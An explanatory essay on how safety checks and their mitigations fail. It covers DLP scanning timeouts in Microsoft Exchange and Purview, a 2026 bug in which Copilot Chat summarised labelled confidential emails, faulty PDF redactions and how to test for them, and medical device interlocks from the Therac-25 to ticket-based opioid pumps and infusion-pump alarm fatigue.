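Whether "Audit" is the right action depends on the cause of the failure. It suits a rare, accidental timeout. Throttling is more worrying because it may affect many emails in the same busy hour, as a scanner outage would, and nobody will notice unless they read the log. The new feature lets an administrator choose a different action for each type of error. For example, a bank could log throttled scans but block emails whose scans timed out if it suspected that someone was causing the timeouts.

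Forcepoint, another DLP vendor, suggests a stricter response in *Use Case 4*. An optional Exchange rule rejects an email if its header reports a failed scan, a timeout or an unexpected error, and sends an incident report to an address the administrator chooses. A thief would gain nothing by making the scanner time out, but a scanner outage would bounce every email. A rejection is still less disruptive than a hold that nobody knows about, because the sender gets an explanation, such as "DLP Processing Error", and can try again later or telephone the customer.

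### Unscanned files on employees' computers

Microsoft's *Help protect files that Endpoint Data Loss Prevention fails to scan* gives a sample policy for laptops and other devices. It says that unscanned files might contain sensitive information, "but we don't know". The policy stops employees from copying these files to a USB drive or a network share, but lets them override the block. It doesn't restrict printing, although the feature can.

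As with an unscanned email, the employee can often do the missing check themselves, for example by opening a file whose password they know. The override won't stop a thief, who will confirm that the copy is legitimate. To stop theft, the policy would have to block the copy or ask a second person to confirm it.

Another of Microsoft's sample policies uses the same condition, "Document could not be scanned", and allows no override. In this example, a fictional college turns off scanning for certain automatically generated files to save computing power. It already knows what these files contain and does not want anyone to copy them to a USB drive or a network share. The same condition can therefore justify different defaults, depending on what the organisation knows about the files.

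If several policies apply to a file on a computer, Purview uses the strictest action for each activity. For example, if the scanner reads the first 4 MB of a spreadsheet, finds card numbers and stops, a rule about card numbers can block copying with no override, even if the rule about incomplete scans would have allowed one.

### Ignore, defer or retry

Exchange also has an older kind of rule, called a mail flow rule, which acts on messages in transit. Microsoft's *Set TransportRule* describes a setting for cases in which Exchange can't finish processing such a rule. It has two values:

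- Ignore, the default, sends the message anyway;
- Defer delays the message so that Exchange can try the rule again.

Microsoft's *Mail flow rules in Exchange Server* gives the same default for the 2016 and 2019 versions that companies run on their own machines.

This setting does not distinguish between the two failures. Suppose a rule encrypts every email that contains an account number. Exchange might fail while reading the email, or find the number and then fail to encrypt the message. Both seem to count as rule processing that "can't be completed", so by default Exchange would send the message in both cases.

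Deferral avoids much of this problem by postponing the choice between sending the email and bouncing it. If the fault is temporary, a later attempt will complete the scan or apply the encryption, and the email is only delayed. Deferral therefore suits both failures while a retry has a reasonable chance of success. It doesn't help if an attachment crashes the scanner every time, and it is a poor choice for time-sensitive messages, such as login codes that expire after ten minutes.

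Purview's own DLP rules have a similar setting with a different default. According to Microsoft's *Set DlpComplianceRule*, an administrator can choose among three responses to an error in evaluating a rule:

- Ignore skips the rule and its actions and moves on to the next rule.
- RetryThenBlock tries the rule up to five more times, then drops the message and notifies the sender.
- If the administrator chooses neither, Purview defers the message and keeps retrying.

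Under RetryThenBlock, the first retry comes after 10 minutes and the second after another 20. If the gaps keep growing by 10 minutes, the fifth retry comes two and a half hours after the first failure. The sender then learns that the email did not go out. Under the default, the sender may never learn this, because its description gives no limit on the number of retries.

A company that replaces a mail flow rule with a DLP rule thus changes, perhaps without noticing, whether Exchange sends or defers an email by default when it can't finish processing the rule. Mail flow rules default to sending, and DLP rules to deferring. Forcepoint's stricter response uses a mail flow rule to reject unscanned emails, but its instructions don't include ticking the box for deferral. If Exchange can't finish processing that rule, it will by default let the unscanned email through.

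Even the stricter default for DLP rules probably didn't cover every timeout. Microsoft described classifier timeouts as "previously undetected", although Exchange could defer messages when a rule caused an error. Most likely, a rule could run without an error even when one of its classifiers had returned nothing, so the rule found no match and Exchange had no error to handle.

### Confidential emails in Copilot

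Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is an AI assistant that can answer questions from a user's emails and documents. Organisations can write a Purview data-loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops it from using anything labelled "Confidential". For several weeks in early 2026, Copilot summarised labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though the policy had correctly classed them as excluded.

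Tony Redmond, a Microsoft 365 specialist, reports in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) that customers first raised the problem on 21 January and that other folders seemed unaffected. TechInformed and The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* give further details. The Stack saw Microsoft's messages to customers.

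| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the problem |
| 3 February | Microsoft issues an advisory, blames a "code issue" and starts to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the problem |
| 10 February | The fix is still rolling out, and Microsoft now dates the problem to 21 January |
| 18 February | Microsoft is contacting some of the affected users |
| 19 February | Some users have confirmed that the fix works, and Microsoft expects to finish by its next update, due on 24 February |
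| 20 February | The fix has reached most of the affected environments |

It is unclear whether the bug appeared on 21 January or customers only noticed it then. Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations or emails the bug affected.

The emails carried the correct label and the policy specified how to handle them, so the check itself had not failed. When an employee sends a confidential email to a colleague, one copy goes to the colleague's inbox and another stays in the employee's Sent Items. The policy apparently still protected the first copy but not the second, much like a redaction that changes only one copy of a text.

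Microsoft told ITPro that the bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Copilot was summarising emails that the users themselves had written. Microsoft said its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but that Copilot had not behaved as intended. Microsoft had since deployed a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide.

If Microsoft is right about access, each summary probably did little harm (H was low in the earlier formula), even though the organisation almost certainly wanted the email excluded (p was high). But an organisation may want to keep documents away from an AI system for reasons unrelated to who can read them. For example, a law firm might have promised a client that no AI tool would process the client's documents, and Microsoft's statement about access would not show that the firm had kept this promise.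 A policy can also remain intact, in that nobody has changed or deleted it, while the software doesn't apply it.

The Stack asked Microsoft whether any data had left customers' organisations or crossed boundaries within them, but received no answer. It later updated its article with Microsoft's general statement about access.

### When the Copilot failure was confirmed

One person can confirm a failure while others still believe that the mitigation works. A user who knew about the policy and saw a summary of a labelled email immediately had good evidence that the policy had failed, at least for that email. Microsoft had customers' reports from 21 January but did not issue its advisory until 3 February. By then it had confirmed the failure by tracing the problem to its own code.

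Many customers got confirmation even later. The first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which an administrator could easily mistake for a complaint about summary quality. The alert attracted little attention until the news site BleepingComputer reported it about two weeks later. Redmond writes that his own organisation was affected and that he learned of the problem from a reader's comment.

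An affected organisation knew that the exclusion had failed, but it might not have known which emails Copilot had summarised, or for whom. The Stack's article reports that Microsoft believed it had fully fixed the bug, but the update it quotes says only that some users had seen an improvement and that Microsoft expected to finish soon. A customer reading this on 19 February still needed to confirm that the fix had reached its own system.

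While the outcome was uncertain, Microsoft could in principle have stopped Copilot from reading Sent Items and Drafts altogether until the fix had reached everyone. Users would have lost answers based on those two folders, but the rest of Copilot would have kept working. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on how many customers had a strong reason for the exclusion, which Microsoft was best placed to estimate.

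Customers could have found the fault with a simple test. Redmond sent an email labelled "Confidential" about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content because of its sensitivity. This reply shows that Copilot found the email and withheld its content. The fix had already reached Redmond's system, so the test doesn't show how Copilot behaved in January.

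If Copilot had replied that it knew of no such project, the test would have been inconclusive, since the search might not have found the email yet. Bertram (2026) avoids this problem in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* by asking Copilot the same question before and after the policy takes effect. If the first answer contains the confidential detail and the second doesn't, the policy is the likely reason. A company could repeat the question each day with one labelled test message in every mail folder, since testing only the inbox would have missed this bug.

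### Text under a black box

A failed PDF redaction can be as hard to see as the Copilot bug, because the page looks right. A PDF file stores a page as a series of drawing instructions. In simplified form, a badly redacted page might contain these two:

```
write "Account 4417 0923 5518" at position (72, 640)
fill a black rectangle over the digits
```

A black rectangle drawn over an account number hides the digits on the screen and on paper, but the instruction that displays them is still in the file. A reader can often select the black area, copy it and paste the account number into another document. A proper redaction tool deletes the digits from that instruction and then draws the rectangle to show that something is missing.

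The digits may also remain elsewhere in the file. A scanned page often has an invisible text layer that makes it searchable, and covering the image does not change that layer. Some programs save edits by adding them to the end of the PDF, which leaves the earlier version inside. Attachments and document properties can contain more copies.

In December 2025, the US Department of Justice published a large collection of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Readers recovered blacked-out passages in some of the files by copying and pasting the text. A test before publication would have revealed the faulty redactions.

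### Testing the finished file

Even if a redaction tool reports success, someone has to test the file to confirm that the information is gone. The test should use the exact file that will be sent, and preferably a different program from the one that made the redactions. The tester extracts all the text and searches it for the redacted information, such as an account number. Removing spaces and line breaks before searching helps, because PDF files can store a number in several pieces.

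The tester should also search for a control phrase that ought to remain in the file, such as the customer's surname. This serves the same purpose as Bertram's first question to Copilot. If the search can't find the control phrase, its failure to find the redacted text doesn't show that the text was removed.

| What the extracted text contains | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|
| The account number | The redaction failed |
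| The control phrase but not the account number | The redaction worked, as far as this test can show |
| Neither | Inconclusive, because the program may be unable to read the file |

The last result is common with scanned pages, which may contain only an image. The tester then needs software that recognises text in images. It can find digits still visible on the page, but it can't detect an invisible text layer, so a thorough test uses both methods.

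Searching for a particular number works only if the tester knows what the tool should have removed. A publisher that receives thousands of redacted files from other people usually doesn't know this. Free Law Project, a US non-profit, offers a program called x-ray for this situation. It looks for rectangles in a PDF with letters in the same place, then draws that part of the page as an image and checks whether it is all one colour. If it is, the letters are in the file but invisible to the reader, and x-ray reports a bad redaction.

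A good test can greatly reduce the uncertainty about whether a redaction worked. Suppose a redaction tool fails on 10% of files, and a test catches 95% of the failures without raising false alarms. Of 1,000 files, 100 have a failed redaction, and the test catches 95 of them. The other 905 files pass, including five with a failed redaction. A file that passes therefore has about a 0.6% chance of a failed redaction, down from 10% before the test.

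If the test finds the account number, the redaction has failed and the publisher should withhold the file. The publisher can then try another tool, or cover the number with a rectangle and convert the page into an image, which removes the text underneath but makes the document harder to search. Either way, the publisher needs to test the new file. If the test crashes, the publisher should also withhold the file, because the redaction is still unconfirmed.

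Redacted text can leak information even when it has been deleted correctly. If the letters on either side of a redaction stay exactly where they were, the width of the gap limits which words could have filled it. For example, "Williams" is wider than "Ellis" in most typefaces, so a reader with a short list of possible names may be able to rule some out.

An account number is harder to guess from the width of the gap it leaves than a name is, because most typefaces give every digit the same width. The gap shows how many digits there were but not which ones. For a name, a publisher can replace the deleted text with a fixed-width label and let the rest of the line move. A search for the deleted name would find nothing whether or not the publisher did this, so the tester also has to check the spacing.

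## Medical device interlocks

An interlock prevents an action unless a certain condition holds. A microwave oven's interlock cuts the power when the door is open. In medicine, interlocks keep a radiation beam off until the machine's parts are in position, or stop a drug pump when a patient's breathing weakens. Every interlock contains a check and a mitigation, and either can fail. In the oven, the door switch can wrongly report that the door is closed, or the power can stay on even though the switch correctly reports an open door.

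IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, requires a device to remain free of unacceptable risk when any single fault occurs. A broken sensor and a jammed shut-off valve each count as a single fault, so the manufacturer has to plan for each. If one fault inevitably causes another, the standard treats the two as a single fault.

A designer can meet this rule with a single protection whose failure is extremely unlikely, such as reinforced insulation. Otherwise the device needs a second protection, and the designer must show either that the second one will almost certainly outlast the device or that somebody will discover the first failure before the second protection fails.

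Finding and repairing faults early makes it much less likely that all of a machine's safeguards will be broken at the same time. Suppose a machine has two independent safety switches, and each has a 1% chance of failing in any year. If nobody tests them, the chance that both are broken after ten years is about 0.9%. If a technician tests both every day and repairs any fault immediately, both have to fail on the same day, and the chance of that in ten years is about one in 365,000.

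### Two ways to stop the Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had fitted an earlier model, the Therac-20, with independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but relied on software for much of this protection in the Therac-25.

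AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10^-11, without justifying the figure. A figure that low makes a single software protection look so reliable that the single-fault rule seems to require nothing more.

*The Operator Interface* describes two ways the machine could interrupt a treatment. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. A "treatment pause" was for errors that the designers considered less serious, and the operator could clear it by pressing "P" for "proceed" up to five times before the machine suspended the treatment. The operator did not have to give a reason for pressing the key, unlike with an emergency override in a hospital's records system.

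Operators had little help recognising a dangerous pause. Some messages were only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions and her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

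On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, corrected it to "e" for electrons and started the beam. Because she had made the correction quickly, the software set some parts of the machine for one mode and the rest for the other. It apparently had no check for such a mismatch. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which an AECL technician later testified meant that the dose had been either too high or too low. The display indicated that the machine had delivered only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed "P" to continue the treatment.

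The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the beam came on again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He had been prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the accident. In April, the same operator made and corrected the same typing error with another patient, who died three weeks after the treatment.

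The machine detected a problem with the dose, but its check was inconclusive on the most important point, whether the dose was too high or too low. The low reading was probably false because the radiation had saturated the sensors. The machine stopped the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, and then let the operator restart treatment with one key. Even if only one such pause in 1,000 followed an overdose, requiring a reset would have been right as long as a second overdose was more than 999 times as bad as the delay.

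Modern infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, may also have two levels of protection. *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times* describes pumps in which a clinician can override a "soft" dose limit after acknowledging a warning. A "hard" limit, for doses that would be toxic or likely to cause harm, requires the clinician to enter a safe dose. Having two levels works only if the manufacturer makes the dangerous cases impossible to override, which AECL had failed to do with Malfunction 54.

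The Therac-20 contained the same software bug as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped whenever new students used the machine, sometimes three times a week. The students edited their entries in unusual ways, which triggered the bug, and the protective circuits then kept the beam off. Staff had been replacing the fuses without realising that the software was faulty, so a patient could have received an overdose if those circuits had failed.

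### The counter that rolled over to zero

A different bug caused the last of the six accidents, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987. The Therac-25 had a turntable that moved equipment into the beam's path. To check the patient's alignment, operators used the turntable's "field-light" position, which put a mirror in that path. They then had to press a "set" button or type a command to return the turntable to the treatment position.

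As Leveson and Turner explain, the software checked the position as follows:

1. A routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times during each setup while it waited for the machine to be ready. On every pass, it added 1 to a variable called Class3.
2. A second routine, running at the same time, read Class3. If the value was not zero, this routine checked the position and set a fault flag if it was wrong. If the value was zero, the routine skipped the check.
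3. Set-Up Test read the fault flag. If there was no fault, the treatment could begin.

Class3 occupied one byte of memory, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 therefore gave 0. With the turntable still in the field-light position, the passes went like this:

| Pass | Class3 | Position check | Fault flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | 254 | Runs | Fault |
| 255 | 255 | Runs | Fault |
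| 256 | 0 | Skipped | No fault |
| 257 | 1 | Runs | Fault |

The operator gave the "set" command at the moment Class3 rolled over to zero. The beam came on at full energy while the mirror was still in its path. After five or six seconds the machine paused, and the operator pressed "P". The patient should have received 86 rads in total, but AECL estimated from its measurements that he received 4,000 to 5,000 in each of the two attempts. He already had terminal cancer and died in April from complications related to the overdose.

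AECL's engineers tested the machine and at first found nothing wrong. If the command is equally likely to arrive on any pass, the software skips the check an average of once in 256 times. A tester would have to repeat the sequence about 770 times for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, but if a clinic set up 100 patients with the same sequence, the chance of at least one skipped check would be about 32%.

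The software treated this inconclusive check as a pass, just as GitHub reports skipped jobs as successes. A zero in Class3 was supposed to mean that the settings were consistent with treatment, and Class3 had no value that meant "not checked".

The software should have kept the beam off until a completed check had shown the turntable in the right position. An operator gives the "set" command when the turntable is in the wrong position, so harm is almost certain if the beam comes on at that moment. The usual argument for leniency after an accidental failure, that an unscanned email is probably harmless because most emails are, therefore does not apply.

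AECL corrected the bug by giving Class3 a fixed non-zero value on every pass. A director at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator, was not convinced that the software was free of other dangerous faults. The final plan therefore included changes that would help even against unknown bugs.

| Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| Class3 always has a non-zero value | The software could skip the position check |
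| A separate sensor shows the operator the turntable's position | Nobody had independent evidence of the position |
| An interlock circuit keeps the beam off if the turntable is in the wrong position | Only software stood between a wrong position and the patient |
| A circuit stops the beam after one excessive pulse | The old stop came too late |
| Every dose-related interruption requires a full restart | One key could resume a dangerous treatment |
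| Messages in words replace the numbers | Operators could not recognise a dangerous fault |

An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the Yakima overdose, but AECL had not yet installed them.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL blamed a small switch, modified its machines and wrote that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". The repair made the staff at Yakima less suspicious. When a patient there developed a striped burn that December, they did not believe that the modified machine could have caused it, and they X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

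### A pump that needs permission to run

After surgery, many patients control their own pain relief with a pump that delivers an opioid, such as morphine, when they press a button. An overdose can stop their breathing. The pumps limit the dose, but *A Safety Argument Strategy for PCA Closed-Loop Systems* (Feng, King and colleagues, 2014) lists several ways a patient can still receive too much. Staff may enter the wrong settings, load the wrong concentration or overestimate how much the patient can tolerate, or a visitor may press the button.

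Researchers have therefore designed an interlock for these pumps. A pulse oximeter, with a clip on the patient's finger, measures the oxygen in the blood and sends its readings to a computer called the supervisor, which can stop the pump. In the version that Lee, Ayoub and colleagues (2016), in *Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe, the supervisor acts when the readings enter an "alarming" region. The pump has to stop before the patient reaches a "critical" region of imminent danger, so the design must satisfy

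total delay ≤ t_crit

where t_crit is the shortest time in which a patient can pass from one region to the other. This is the medical counterpart of process safety time in an industrial plant. Mangharam and Pappas, in *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS*, give these worst-case delays:

- 1 second for the oximeter;
- 0.5 seconds for the network;
- 0.2 seconds for the supervisor;
- 0.1 seconds for the pump to process the order;
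- 2 seconds for the pump to stop;
- 10 seconds for the change in the drug to affect the patient.

The total is 13.8 seconds. In their simple model of a patient, the oxygen level falls towards a minimum C along an exponential curve, C + A·e^(−αt), where α determines how fast it falls. The time it takes to drop from a level s₁ to a lower level s₂ is then

t_crit = (1/α) · ln((s₁ − C) / (s₂ − C))

Suppose the alarming region begins at 90%, the critical region begins at 80% and C is 70%. If α is 0.02 per second, the patient takes about 35 seconds to go from alarming to critical, and the interlock stops the pump in time. A patient whose oxygen falls three times as quickly takes only about 12 seconds, and the pump stops too late. Starting the alarming region at 93% would be just enough to fix this, but it would also stop the pump for more patients who are in no danger.

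This calculation assumes that every component works. If the clip slips off the patient's finger, the supervisor gets no reading and the check is inconclusive. Lee and colleagues consider it safe to stop an opioid pump for a reasonable time, since the patient will be in more pain but won't stop breathing. They were similarly cautious with an intensive-care alarm, counting a reading that suddenly drops to zero as "Low" until the signal returns.

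According to mLab, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, the pump in the basic design keeps delivering the drug at its programmed rate unless the supervisor stops it. If the network fails, the supervisor may be unable to reach the pump, and the interlock then fails open.

The most dangerous case is a lost stop order. The supervisor has found that the patient is in danger and ordered the pump to stop, but the order never arrives. The supervisor can safely repeat the order, but the repeats may get lost too.

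Mangharam and Pappas propose that the supervisor instead send permission for the pump to run for a limited time. Feng and colleagues call this permission a "ticket". If no new ticket arrives, the pump stops when the current one expires.

| What fails | Pump that runs until told to stop | Pump that runs on tickets |
|---|---|---|
| The oximeter's reading | Keeps running, unless the supervisor treats the gap as danger | Stops at expiry, if the supervisor issues no tickets without readings |
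| The network | Keeps running | Stops at expiry |
| The stop order | Keeps running | Stops at expiry |

The supervisor stops the pump by sending no more tickets, which a broken network can't prevent. It may not be able to detect whether the pump is running now, but it can determine from the last ticket's expiry time when the pump should have stopped.

A ticket must expire before a patient who was well when the supervisor issued it could reach the critical region. Very short tickets would stop the pump needlessly when messages are lost. If the supervisor sends a ticket every 10 seconds and each lasts 65 seconds, the pump stops only after six losses in a row. This would almost never happen if each message independently had a 1% chance of being lost, but networks tend to lose many messages together.

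### What the proofs cover

In *Linking abstract analysis to concrete design*, Murugesan, Sokolsky and colleagues proved two properties of the interlock using UPPAAL, a program that can examine every possible behaviour of a model that includes time. If the patient's oxygen level falls below 90%, the pump will eventually stop. If nobody restarts the pump while the patient is in danger, the level will return to at least 91%.

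"Eventually" sets no deadline, so the first property alone would allow a pump that stopped too late. Lee and colleagues describe a separate verification of the timing, which shows that the pump always stops within t_crit. Both results depend on simplified models of the patient. Lee and colleagues' model uses ranges of values to represent different patients, but assumes that oxygen levels change in proportion to the amount of drug in the blood. They also warn that a drop in oxygen may appear only after harm is done. Measuring exhaled carbon dioxide would reveal the problem much sooner, but is more expensive and more invasive.

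Murugesan and colleagues' two proofs do not cover tickets, because the pump in their model obeys orders to stop and restart. mLab reports a design that can guarantee safety when the network fails. Feng and colleagues offer a preliminary argument that a pump with tickets is at least as safe as the same pump without an interlock. If a ticket is lost, the patient receives no more of the drug than the pump would deliver without the interlock. The same is true if a ticket has the wrong time limit, provided the pump handles tickets correctly.

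This argument is weakest on how nurses behave. Feng and colleagues note that nurses who rely on the interlock may check patients less often or choose more aggressive treatment. If a stop command then failed to reach the pump, the patient would be worse off than with an ordinary pump and an attentive nurse. They propose training and a reliable alarm for interlock failures.

*Open PCA Pump Requirements* (2020), a specification for a pump of this kind, includes several such alarms. If the hospital's device network fails, the pump shows this on its control panel and switches all its own alarms back on. If the pump can't make a sound, it must not deliver the drug, because nobody would hear a later alarm. If the same sequence of alert, stop and restart happens three times in ten minutes, the pump stops and sounds an alarm. The Therac-25 let an operator press "P" five times, with no such time limit.

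After some alarms, the specification requires the pump to slow to 1 millilitre an hour, which keeps the vein open, instead of stopping completely. If the pump delivers too much of the drug, the specification requires a complete stop in one place and the slower rate in another. Engineers would have to decide which applies before building the pump, since a pump that has lost control of its flow may be unable to maintain the slower rate.

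### When the glucose signal is lost

Automated insulin systems for people with diabetes use a similar loop, in which a sensor measures glucose and a controller adjusts an insulin pump. Lee and colleagues point out that stopping the pump is not a safe default, because high glucose is harmful too. Mangharam and Pappas conclude that glucose control has "no trivial fail-safe mode". Even a working sensor can be wrong by up to 15%, so the controller may have imprecise information before it loses the signal.

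Systems on sale in the mid-2020s fell back on a preset insulin rate. After 20 minutes without a reading, the Omnipod 5 switched to a limited mode that used the lower of the user's programmed rate and the rate the system had learned. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G could deliver a fixed "safe basal" rate for up to four hours before it returned control to the user.

Choosing the lower rate makes sense because too much insulin can make a person unconscious within an hour or so, while too little usually takes several hours to become dangerous. The fallback therefore gives the user time to replace the sensor or measure glucose with a finger prick. It does not work indefinitely, because the preset rate can't adjust for a meal or an illness.

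A separate section of US regulations, 21 CFR 880.5730, covers pumps that accept commands from another device. It requires manufacturers to keep treatment safe when communication breaks down and when it resumes. They must show through testing that the pump properly handles and logs commands and malfunctions during the interruption. The pump must also record the commands it received and its confirmations. Under this section, the manufacturer chooses the fallback and how soon it begins.

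The record of confirmations matters because a dose of insulin, unlike an order to stop, is not safe to repeat. If the controller gets no reply to an order, it can read the pump's record once the connection returns to find out how much insulin the user received.

### Devices that cannot simply stop

Some devices can kill a patient if they stop. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* says that a failed insulin pump, pacemaker or implanted defibrillator could kill a patient by giving too much treatment or too little.

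A pacemaker senses the heart's own beats and sends an electrical pulse when one is missing. If interference prevents it from detecting the heartbeat, the check is inconclusive, and many pacemakers default to sending pulses at a fixed rate. An unnecessary pulse is usually harmless, though in rare cases it can trigger a dangerous rhythm, whereas a missing pulse may stop the circulation of a patient whose heart depends on the device.

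During an operation, staff sometimes pause the ventilator to keep the patient's lungs still for an X-ray. Lee and colleagues report that patients have died because nobody restarted it. The X-ray machine could pause and restart the ventilator automatically, but a lost restart command would then be deadly. Lee and colleagues consider it safer for the ventilator to send its current state to the X-ray machine, which can take the picture between two breaths. If the connection fails, the ventilator keeps running and the X-ray machine takes no picture.

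That solution is not available when two devices must never operate together. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* (Zhao and Yang, 2017) discusses laser surgery in a patient's airway. The ventilator must reduce the oxygen flow before the laser starts, or the airway may catch fire. It must restore the flow afterwards, or the patient may die.

Zhao and Yang suggest sending the two orders in separate rounds of communication. The supervisor first orders the ventilator to reduce the oxygen, and waits for an acknowledgement before it allows the laser to start. If the acknowledgement gets lost, the laser stays off and the surgeon has to wait. Afterwards, the supervisor waits for confirmation that the laser is off before it restores the oxygen. A lost message is much more dangerous at this stage, because the patient can't go long on reduced oxygen.

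An earlier design, which Zhao and Yang extend, reduces this danger by sending each device a list of instructions for several rounds. A device that hears nothing new follows the next item on its list, and the last item puts it into a safe mode. The lists might look like this:

| Round | Laser | Ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | Low oxygen |
| 2 | Off | Low oxygen |
| 3 | Off | Normal oxygen |

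If both devices lose contact after round 1, the laser switches off before the oxygen returns. But if only the laser receives new lists in rounds 2 and 3, it will still be on when the ventilator restores the oxygen. The supervisor must therefore wait for the ventilator to acknowledge each list before sending the next. The laser would then get a new list in round 2 but not in round 3, when it would switch off.

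The lists also depend on the laser responding to commands. Zhao and Yang assume in their model that a device with a hardware fault switches to a safe mode. If the laser stays on after a command to turn off, neither oxygen level is safe for long, and the surgeon has to cut power to the laser or remove it from the airway.

Drugs that raise blood pressure pose a similar problem, since a sudden stop can be dangerous for a patient who depends on them. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review of automated pumps for these drugs, calls for reliable acknowledgement of messages and a planned response when any component becomes unavailable. If the blood-pressure signal is lost briefly, continuing at the last rate and calling a nurse is probably safer than stopping, but this becomes less likely the longer the signal is missing.

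### The cost of stopping too readily

An infusion pump usually sounds an alarm when it detects an upstream occlusion, a blockage between the bag of medicine and the pump. A real blockage means the patient is getting too little of the drug or none, while a false alarm may interrupt the treatment.

West and colleagues (2025), whose abstract appears in IVTeam's *Principles of infusion pump safety*, counted 112,875 upstream occlusion events among 389,604 infusions started over six months at a large US health system. They call this a failure rate of 29%, but it is a count of events per infusion, so the share of infusions affected may be lower if some had several events. At about 620 events a day, even two minutes of a nurse's time for each would total more than 20 hours a day.

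The abstract does not divide these events into real blockages and false alarms. West and colleagues treated them as part of a wider problem in which pumps also delivered too much or too little of a drug and sounded alarms that staff could not clear. A team of specialists tested the pumps and examined the tubing with X-ray scans. Its work led to a national recall, the removal of faulty pumps and new training. The cause was still under investigation, but West and colleagues report that they had prevented serious harm to patients. They recommend constant vigilance, cooperation between professions and acceptance that the problem is complex.

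Two recalls by Baxter show that the same alarm can fail in opposite ways. In December 2021, Baxter warned that its Spectrum infusion pumps might not repeat the blockage alarm if a nurse restarted them without fully clearing the blockage. A pump could then appear to work normally while delivering too little of the drug or none. According to FDAnews' *FDA Provides Update on Baxter’s Recall of Sigma Spectrum Infusion Pump*, Baxter had received 51 reports of serious injuries and three reports of deaths over five years that might be connected with the problem. The recall covered 277,450 products.

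In June 2023, Baxter recalled more than 22,000 Spectrum pumps because a software upgrade had caused false upstream occlusion alarms. ONS Voice reports that the alarms interrupted or delayed treatment and added to clinicians' fatigue. According to MedTech Dive, Baxter planned to return the pumps to an earlier version of the software but said that hospitals could keep using them until then. The FDA put both recalls in its most serious class. FDA's *Baxter Healthcare Corporation Recalls SIGMA Spectrum Infusion Pumps with Master Drug Library* warns that the pumps with false alarms could cause serious injuries or deaths. If a patient needs the drug to stay alive, stopping the pump needlessly can therefore be as serious as failing to stop it when necessary.

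False alarms also affect how staff respond to real ones. *Intravenous smart pump alarms in everyday hospital use* counted 5,129,505 alarms for 1,102,303 infusions over two years at one US medical centre, or 4.65 per infusion. Giuliano, a nursing researcher, says in AACN's *Journal Examines Safety Issues Around Use of IV Pumps* that most pump alarms have technical causes and are resolved without a change in treatment. Because the pumps do not distinguish critical from non-critical events, staff become less sensitive to alarms and respond later. IVTeam's *Intravenous smart pump alarm fatigue* summarises an article by Nyarko and Giuliano (2025) that attributes alarm fatigue to inconsistent alarm design and too little attention to the people who use the pumps.

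A distinct alarm matters especially for confirmed failures. Suppose one pump alarm in 10,000 means that the supervisor has ordered a pump to stop and the pump is still running. If nurses reach only 70% of alarms within a minute and this one sounds like the rest, they will take longer than a minute to reach about 30% of the failed stops. The evidence of harm may be nearly conclusive, but the nurse hears only another pump alarm. The operators at Three Mile Island also had trouble telling important alarms from the rest.

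The harm from a needless stop therefore includes its effect on other patients. In the threshold formula, B rises if each false alarm makes staff slower to answer the next real one. A designer who ignores this will set the threshold for stopping too low.

Combining several measurements is one way to reduce the noise. Lee and colleagues describe an alarm for patients recovering from heart surgery that uses blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen level. They applied it to 751 minutes of recorded data from nine patients. It was active for 55% of the time that the standard alarms were, and it covered nine of the ten times staff intervened. It probably missed the other because the patient's measurements were changing in a worrying way but had not yet reached worrying levels. With only ten interventions, the true share of missed cases could be much higher than one in ten.

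A filter like this suits alarms indicating that a patient may be in trouble. An alarm for a failed stop should bypass it and have its own sound, because the supervisor has already classified the patient as in danger and a nurse may need to stop the pump by hand.
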